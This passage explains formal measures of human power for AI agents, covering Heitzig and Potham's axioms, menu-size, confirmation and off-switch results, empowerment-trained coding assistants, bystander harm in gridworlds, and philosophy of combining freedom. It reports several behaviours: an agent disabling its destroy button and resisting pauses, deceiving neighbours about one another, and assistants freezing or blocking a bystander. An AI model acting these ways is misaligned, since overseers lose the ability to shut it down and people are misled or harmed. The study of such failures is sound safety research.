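Heitzig and Potham object that information in bits has no clear meaning in terms of what people can achieve. Their own measure starts from goals. A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want, and every state must belong to at least one goal. The person's capability to attain g from state s is

C(g, s) = 1 if g already holds in s, and otherwise γ times the expected value of C in the next state

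If the world has reached an end state without g, C is 0. With the discount factor γ just below 1, C is roughly the probability that the person attains g, reduced a little for delay. The agent needs a model of how a person with goal g would act, including their mistakes.

The person's power adds up these capabilities over all possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. If a person can attain any one of k goals for certain, their power is log₂ k, the same as their empowerment.

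Four of the axioms behind this formula resemble those behind counting, with goals in place of options:

- **Neutrality:** only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. This plays the part of anonymity.
- **Strict increase:** more capability for any goal means more power. This is a form of monotonicity.
- **Independence:** a goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which state offers more power.
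- **Unreachable goals:** adding a goal with a capability of 0 changes nothing.

Heitzig and Potham prove from these axioms that power must depend on a sum of f(C) over the goals, for some increasing function f. Foster had conjectured this form. Three more axioms settle the rest of the formula. Under the first, *reliability preference*, shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so f must curve upwards. Under the second, delaying everything equally never changes which state ranks higher, which leaves only functions of the form C^ζ. Under the third, a person's power in two unrelated situations adds up, which gives the logarithm.

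The exponent separates the sure buttons from the coin tosses, as Heitzig and Potham (2025) show in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the theory:

| What the person can do | Power if ζ were 1 | Power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two certain outcomes | log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 | log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 |
| Choose between two coin tosses, four outcomes in all | log₂ (4 × ½) = 1 | log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 |
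| Nothing, and one outcome is certain | log₂ 1 = 0 | log₂ 1 = 0 |
| Nothing, and chance picks one of three outcomes | log₂ (3 × ⅓) = 0 | log₂ (3 × 1/9) = −1.58 |

The axioms require only that ζ is above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 because the range of power is then symmetric, from −log₂ k when everything is left to chance to log₂ k for full control over k outcomes. Symmetry is a weaker argument than the axioms, and the last two rows of the table show a drawback of choosing 2. Neither person has any control, yet the one who always ends up on the same bus has 1.58 bits more power than the one whom chance puts on a bus, a tram or a train.

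Neutrality also brings back the tie between the construction agent's plans, unless the designer merges the two cars into one goal. A goal is a set of states, as an attribute was a set of options, so when chance plays no part the sum is an attribute score in which every weight is 1. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the result if some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every state a goal, but then the designer must again decide how to divide the world into states. Their other suggestion is to replace the plain sum with weights that the agent learns from observing people, which gives up neutrality and mostly returns to guessing what people want.

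### How many options should an agent offer?

Klyubin's measure never falls when an agent adds an option. Heitzig and Potham's can, because it includes a person's mistakes. Their model of a fallible chooser is the Boltzmann rule, in which the odds of picking the wanted option over any particular other one are e^β to 1. The higher β is, the more reliably the person chooses. With k options, each leading to a different goal, the chance of getting the wanted one is

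p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and the person's power is log₂ (k · p^ζ). This is highest when

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is 6.4, so the agent offers about six options:

| Options | Chance of getting the one wanted | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.89 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 12 | 40% | 0.95 |
| 24 | 24% | 0.50 |

At the best menu size, the person has a four in ten chance of ending up with something they didn't want. Many people would rather have the menu of three. The best size also depends heavily on β, which has no standard value. It is about 2 for β = 1 and 19 for β = 3.

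The evidence on choice overload only partly supports this result. In a field experiment published by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in 2000, about 30% of the shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% at a display of 24. But when Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect of having more options was close to zero, though it varied a lot between studies. A later review by Alexander Chernev and colleagues found overload more likely when options are hard to compare or people are unsure what they want.

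The jam shoppers also differ from the people in the model, who always choose but sometimes choose wrongly. An agent that used one β for everybody would remove options from a commuter who knows which of 40 trains to catch. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, which would give the agent a reason to make options easier to compare instead of removing them.

### Asking, promising and being switched off

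The menu-size formula is one of four results that Heitzig and Potham prove for small models. Another concerns confirmation. A person wants the agent to do A or B, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The agent can ask again before acting, and if the answers disagree, it starts over. With γ at 0.99, the person's capability to get what they want is 0.891 if the agent obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice, because each question takes time. So it asks once. (The 2025 version said twice.)

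In this model the agent has promised in advance to obey after a set number of confirmations. If it were free to reconsider at that point, it could have a reason to delay an irreversible order a little longer, because carrying out the order ends the choice.

Heitzig and Potham's theorem about promises assumes a perfectly rational person who can't rule out any action the agent hasn't promised not to take. Under that assumption, an agent that can bind itself does at least as well, by its own measure, if it commits to what it would have done anyway, because the person can plan around the commitment. For example, an agent with labelled buttons is more useful than one with the same buttons and no labels.

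The remaining result concerns an agent that can disable its own off switches, a pause button and a destroy button. Each working button gives the person about one more bit of measured power, since stopping the agent is a goal they might have. But pressing a button also takes away the agent's help, temporarily if the person pauses it and permanently if they destroy it. For most settings, the agent disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button on. In one example, where the person has 100 bits with the agent's help and 90 without it, the agent leaves the pause button on only if the chance that the person will pause it at any step is below about 1 in 11.

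That threshold is probably too generous. The proof scores a state with y bits of power as −y^(−ξη), where ξ and η set the aversion to inequality between people and over time. The paper's own definitions imply −2^(−ξηy) instead. Putting this into the same calculation, with ξ and η both at 1, the agent leaves the pause button on only if

γ · p · (2^d − 1) < 1

where p is the chance of a pause at each step and d is the number of bits the person owes to the agent's help. If d is 3, the limit on p is about 1 in 7. If d is 10, as in the example, it is about 1 in 1,000.

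On either calculation, the more an agent helps people, or believes it does, the harder it becomes to switch off. Unlike Turner and colleagues' method, a measure of human power doesn't penalize gains in the agent's own abilities, and it counts the agent's help as part of the person's power. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the agent assume a small probability, at each step, that it will break down or even turn against people. That should discourage plans that leave people dependent on it.

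### What they expect but haven't proved

Heitzig and Potham make several other predictions without formal analysis. They expect the agent to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and to hand over something dangerous only if it believes the person won't misuse it. They also expect behaviour that many people would object to. An agent that shares all its research findings might still gain more power than the people it informs, because only the agent can understand some of them. It might also mislead people about one another. Suppose a road gets cleared only if ten neighbours turn up, and each expects the others to stay at home. The agent could raise everybody's power by falsely telling each of them that the rest have agreed to come.

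Heitzig and Potham write that it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power as measured. That defence is weak if the measure is itself in doubt. If the agent deceives a person into clearing a road, that person loses something that no count of attainable goals includes. One remedy they propose is to subtract a term for the gap between what people believe others will do and what the agent predicts. They also worry that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, in which people appear more capable than they are. They call for independent attempts to break the approach.

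The experimental evidence so far is slight. In the 2025 version, an agent shared a small gridworld with a person behind a locked door and treated every open square as somewhere the person might want to go. In all five training runs, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way without having been told that the person wanted to get through.

A more cautious design uses the measure as a limit. The agent would pursue its ordinary task but take only actions that are not expected to reduce long-term human power. This would suit the construction agent better, since its job is to build something. The limit would fail, however, if every available plan were expected to reduce that power.

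### Coding assistants that stop early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied empowerment to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Predictable code reveals little about the programmer's intentions, so the assistant should write that part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

The training needs no ratings from people. Ellis and colleagues took solutions to 4,138 programming problems, written by another language model, cut each at a random point and measured how predictable the following text was. They kept the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold, about 80% in the main simulations, and trained the assistant to produce it and then stop. In tests on 554 new problems, with a language model playing the programmer, the success rate was on average 192% higher than with assistants trained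 on text chosen without regard to predictability.

They then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people each used the trained assistant and an untrained one that could write at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time:

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
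| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Of the 18 participants, 78% said they would enjoy the trained assistant more. This is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less. It is weaker evidence for empowerment, because the trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, and the study had no other assistant with equally short suggestions to compare it with. The threshold, about 6%, was also much looser than in the simulations. All the tasks were competition problems, which differ from everyday programming.

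Ellis and colleagues expect that agents could later take predictable actions on a person's behalf. For the resident, that would mean buying the usual train ticket without asking. Sen's Natasha might resent this kind of help even though she gets what she would have chosen.

Ordinary training may instead lead assistants to weaken human power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users sometimes rate conversations favourably even when these could weaken their control over their own decisions. Companies use such ratings to train preference models, which score an assistant's answers during its own training. The paper argues that if the ratings reflect how satisfied people feel at the time, standard training may not reliably prevent this loss of control, and preference models should include empowerment explicitly. Designers who do that have to be clear about whose empowerment the score measures.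 *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures the agents' own empowerment as a sign of their capability, and Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to raise its own empowerment would seek power in general.

### The person nobody asked the agent to help

An assistant that raises one person's power can lower somebody else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in 400 randomly generated gridworlds, each with a user, a bystander and boxes that block the way. They trained assistants either to raise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and never trained them on the bystander's interests. They then checked whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened:

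| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever they got near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant modelled the bystander's movements as random and planned around them. It still did harm in other ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the round.

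Some of the measured harm is a failure to help. In another layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because moving it doesn't help the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes move the box, so leaving it is measured as a loss for the bystander. Under a side-effect penalty with an inaction baseline, leaving the box would not be penalized.

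Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the equally weighted sum of the two people's empowerment. They ran it on 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander. The assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues note that there is no established answer to whom an assistant should put first.

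## How should the freedom of several people be combined?

Suppose two residents share a street with one parking space, and a car park ten minutes' walk away never fills up. If the construction agent lists their options separately, each resident has two, the space and the car park, which makes four. But only one of them can use the space on any evening, so the total overstates what they can do together. An agent that protects a whole town has to account for such conflicts before it adds up the residents' options.

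### Ranking rules instead of menus

When people interact, it is often unclear which options belong on a person's menu. According to *Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021), Pattanaik showed in 1994 that this problem arises even in a simple economy where people trade goods. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy studied how to rank people's opportunity sets when others are present in *Individual Freedom of Choice in a Social Setting* (1996).

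Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, proposes ranking *game forms* instead. A game form is a set of rules specifying who takes part, what each person may do, and what outcome follows from each combination of actions, but not what anyone prefers. In one of Bervoets's examples, a man walks in a forest every weekend until a new law lets his neighbours hunt there. He can still take the walk, but he might now get shot. In another, a country that allowed only traditional medicine lets doctors practise modern medicine too, and patients benefit even though only the doctors gained an option.

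One could try to keep menus by treating "a walk with no hunters about" and "a walk among hunters" as separate options. Bervoets objects that the walker could then choose between them, which would mean choosing what the hunters do.

Bervoets gives axioms for two rankings of game forms, both from the point of view of one person with a known preference. *Max* compares the best outcomes the person could get if everyone else acted favorably. *MaxMin* compares the best outcomes the person can guarantee, whatever the others do. For a resident who wants the parking space and cares only about where they park, Max ranks a shared space as equal to a private one, and MaxMin ranks it no higher than having no space. Both rankings stay the same whether the resident shares the space with one person or a hundred.

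The rankings are this extreme because of their axioms. One axiom for Max is that giving other people more options never reduces your freedom, and one for MaxMin is that it never increases your freedom. Together they imply that other people's options make no difference to your freedom, as the literature on menus had assumed. Bervoets calls Max too naive, finds MaxMin more acceptable, and would like rankings that take account of every outcome.

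Taking account of every outcome requires some idea of how likely each one is. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, defines a person's *equilibrium menu* as the outcomes they can achieve given how everybody else actually behaves. Sher's example is a bicycle that a community owns jointly. If somebody else has it a third of the time, a member who wants to go somewhere can use it two times in three. Members' needs might conflict only one time in six, but because they keep the bicycle in their rooms in case they want it later, it is unavailable twice as often. The freedom it gives them therefore depends on their habits as well as the rules.

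Suppose each resident finds the parking space free two evenings in three. If we weight each option by the probability that it is available, each resident has 1⅔ options, and together they have 3⅓. That is less than the four on their separate menus, but more than the three they would have if one of them owned the space.

Rommeswinkel uses behaviour differently, by measuring how much information people's choices carry about what happens to them and adding up the results over everyone. The main example is a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. A Black passenger whom the driver told to stand for a white passenger could legally refuse, so refusing would be on her menu of options. But the driver could call the police, and a passenger who refused risked arrest and losing her job, so very few did. Whether she sat or went to jail depended on the driver and her race, and little on her own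 choices.

This is close to effective empowerment, which was 0 bits for a resident who always takes the train. Rommeswinkel avoids that result by measuring the freedom of a role, such as "passenger", rather than an individual's freedom. If some people always ride and others always walk, the role still offers a choice.

### Is the total fixed?

The philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that people's total freedom never changes, in which case there would be little point in adding it up. According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Comments on Hillel Steiner’s Essay on Rights* (1996), Steiner holds that a person is unfree to do something only if another person's action makes it impossible, and that no two people can have the same fully specified freedom at once. Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990, but they could not both be free to win. When somebody puts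 a beer in their own fridge, they become free to fetch it and their neighbour becomes unfree to. Steiner concludes that gains and losses always cancel out, which he calls the "Law of Conservation of Liberty".

If that is right, the construction agent can only transfer freedom from the passengers to whoever controls the land by closing the railway. It can't reduce the town's freedom this way, so the only question left is who should have that freedom.

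The reviewer at Bleeding Heart Libertarians replies that a person can be free to take a seat on a bus simply because nobody else is going to take it. Ian Carter replies more generally that Steiner confuses the number of actions a possible world can contain with the number of freedoms it can contain. Only one car can be in the parking space at six o'clock, but if nobody is heading for it, both residents are free to park there. If one of them fits a lock, only that resident is free to. The total can therefore rise or fall with the rules of ownership.

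Carter thinks that a group's freedom is the sum of its members' freedom. The philosopher G. A. Cohen challenged this with a story about ten prisoners. Each is free to leave, but once one does, the others are locked in. Cohen called this collective unfreedom, because the group seems to be trapped even though each prisoner is free. Carter answers that whatever is true in this can be described in terms of individuals, for instance by saying that no prisoner is free to leave after another has left.

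The story matters for an agent that checks each person's options separately. Suppose ten people in the town can't drive and all take the train to work, so a taxi that can make one trip before work stands idle. Any one of them could take the taxi now, so the agent may conclude that closing the railway would strand nobody. But on the first morning after the closure, nine of them couldn't get to work. The agent should instead predict how people would behave under the plan, when each of them would have about one chance in ten of getting the taxi.

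### Should an agent protect options to harm others?

Sher quotes Jeremy Bentham's example of a neighbour who has tied you to a tree. A law can protect you only by forbidding this, which takes away some of the neighbour's liberty. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* raises the same problem about the abolition of slavery in the United States. Abolition gave new freedoms to the people it released, but slaveholders lost the power to command other people's labour, so we can't conclude that the sum of freedom increased without comparing the gains with the loss. Most of us would give that loss no weight, and would not want the case for abolition to depend on such a comparison.

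A measure that treats all options alike gives weight to the option of harming someone else. Suppose a resident has ten options and could also be given a device that jams the neighbour's car. Having the device would add log₂ 11 − log₂ 10, or 0.14 bits, to the resident's power. Using it would cut the neighbour's options from two to one, a loss of 1 bit. An agent that maximises the total number of bits would give the resident the device if the chance of its use were below about one in seven.

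The resident may not need to use it, since a threat could be enough to keep the neighbour out of the parking space. Sher's equilibrium menu can include this effect, because the neighbour's real choice is then between parking elsewhere and having a jammed car. The passengers in Montgomery faced the same kind of choice.

A designer could leave harmful options out of the measure, but would then have to say what counts as harm. Taking the parking space is bad for the other resident, and almost anyone can hurt somebody with a car. The designer would also have to decide how to treat an agent that removes harmful options. It seems reasonable not to penalise an agent whose building work happens to disable the jamming device. Rewarding the agent for removing harmful options would give it a reason to search people's homes for them.

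### From a sum to the worst-off person

An agent that has a good figure for each person's freedom still has to combine the figures. If it simply adds them, the size of the losses matters but not who suffers them. At the other extreme, the *maximin* rule ranks plans by how much freedom each one leaves the person with the least. Economists associate this rule with Rawls, though Rawls applied his principle to primary goods.

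*Be Considerate* proposes rewarding an agent for either the sum of other agents' expected returns or the smallest of them. It multiplies each return by a "caring coefficient" before taking the smallest. Oddly, if the returns are positive, a higher coefficient makes someone less likely to count as the worst off.

Heitzig and Potham derive a rule between these extremes:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

P(s) is everyone's combined power in state s and is unrelated to plan P. The sum is over people, I is each person's power in bits, and ξ (xi), which must be above 0, sets the aversion to inequality. If ξ is 2, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds 1/4, and a person with 2 bits adds 1/16. The sum therefore measures *disempowerment*, and the agent tries to keep it low.

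They reuse most of their axioms for one person's power, with people in place of goals. Neutrality becomes anonymity, so only the amounts of power matter, not who has them. Strict increase, independence and the axiom about equal delays carry over, and additivity applies only when there is a single person. The axioms specific to groups are:

- **Disempowerment focus:** adding an all-powerful person changes nothing.
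- **Inequality aversion:** moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as their order doesn't reverse.
- **Limited trade-off:** no gain to one person, however large, can make up for some losses to another who started with equal power.

Anonymity, strict increase, independence and disempowerment focus imply that P rises with the sum of f(I) over people, for some increasing function f. An equal delay takes the same number of bits from everyone. If this loss must not change the order of states, f can only be a straight line, an exponential that rises faster and faster, or −2^(−ξI), which rises more and more slowly towards zero. Heitzig and Potham use either inequality aversion or limited trade-off to pick the last shape, and additivity to get the logarithm in the formula for P.

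Neither is needed, because disempowerment focus already rules out the other two shapes. Under either shape, an all-powerful person would make the sum infinite, and nobody else's power would matter. Anyone who finds the formula too averse to inequality therefore has to reject disempowerment focus, an axiom that looks much less objectionable.

### How strong is the protection?

Heitzig and Potham prove that if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, raising k other people's power from 1 bit to any level can't make up for cutting one person's power from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 2, this holds for up to three others.

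1. Four people with 1 bit each add 4 × 1/4 = 1 to the sum.
2. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person alone adds 1.
3. The other three always add something, however powerful they become, so the sum is now above 1 and P has fallen.

With four others, the sum starts at 5/4, and the loss is made up if each of the four rises above 2 bits, which means more than four attainable goals. With six others, a third goal for each is enough. The protection is strong, but modest gains for six people can outweigh the loss of the neighbour's last way of getting to work.

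A higher ξ protects the neighbour against more people. Protecting against 10,000 others would require a ξ of about 13.3, and the rule would then hardly differ from maximin. Heitzig and Potham accept that such aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that individuals have some minimal rights. The comparison also assumes that a bit means the same for everyone. If the designer describes a driver's destinations in more detail than the neighbour's, the driver seems more powerful and so gets less protection.

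The formula doesn't always favour equal shares. In the parking example, if ξ and the earlier reliability exponent ζ are both 2, the sum is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 when one resident owns the space. If the residents share it and each finds it free two evenings in three, the sum is lower, at 0.96, so sharing is better. If each finds it free only every other evening, the sum is 1.28, so the agent would give the space to one of them.

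Heitzig and Potham expect inequality aversion to make an agent reluctant to hand out the means to harm others. In the jamming device example, giving the resident an eleventh option lowers the sum by only 0.0017, while jamming the car raises it by 0.75. The agent would hand over the device only if the chance of its use were below about 1 in 430, compared with 1 in 7 under a plain sum of bits. But by the same arithmetic, it would take away an ordinary option, such as a powerful car, if the risk to a person with few options were above about 1 in 430.

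Each new person also adds to the sum and so lowers P, unless that person is all-powerful. For two people with 2 bits each, P is 3, and a third person with 2 bits lowers it to 2.4. An agent that maximises P would have a reason to discourage births, even when the child would have as much power as everyone else. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind, and disputes about who counts as human, when the method covers very large populations.

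### One person's last option or many people's fourth

Suppose the neighbour who can't drive can take the train or stay at home, and the train is of no use to anyone else. Plan P closes the railway, which takes the neighbour from two options to one. Each driver in town has two cars, a bus and the option of staying at home. Plan Q disables one car for each driver, which takes them from four options to three. If the plans are equally good otherwise, the choice depends on the number of drivers:

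| Rule | Smallest number of drivers for which the agent strands the neighbour |
|---|---|
| Sum of options | 2 |
| Sum of bits | 3 |
| Heitzig and Potham, ξ = 1 | 7 |
| Heitzig and Potham, ξ = 2 | 16 |
| Heitzig and Potham, ξ = 4 | 112 |
| Maximin | never |

Maximin protects the neighbour completely but gives the drivers no protection. Under Plan Q, the neighbour's 1 bit is still the lowest figure in town, so an agent using maximin would disable a million cars to save itself a minute's work. A designer who wants to protect the neighbour against any number of drivers could instead set a minimum that no one may fall below and sum the losses above it.

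The table also assumes the agent has only these two plans. If plan P included paying for a taxi whenever the neighbour wanted one, nobody would lose any measured power, and every rule would rank plan P above plan Q except maximin, which would rank them equally.
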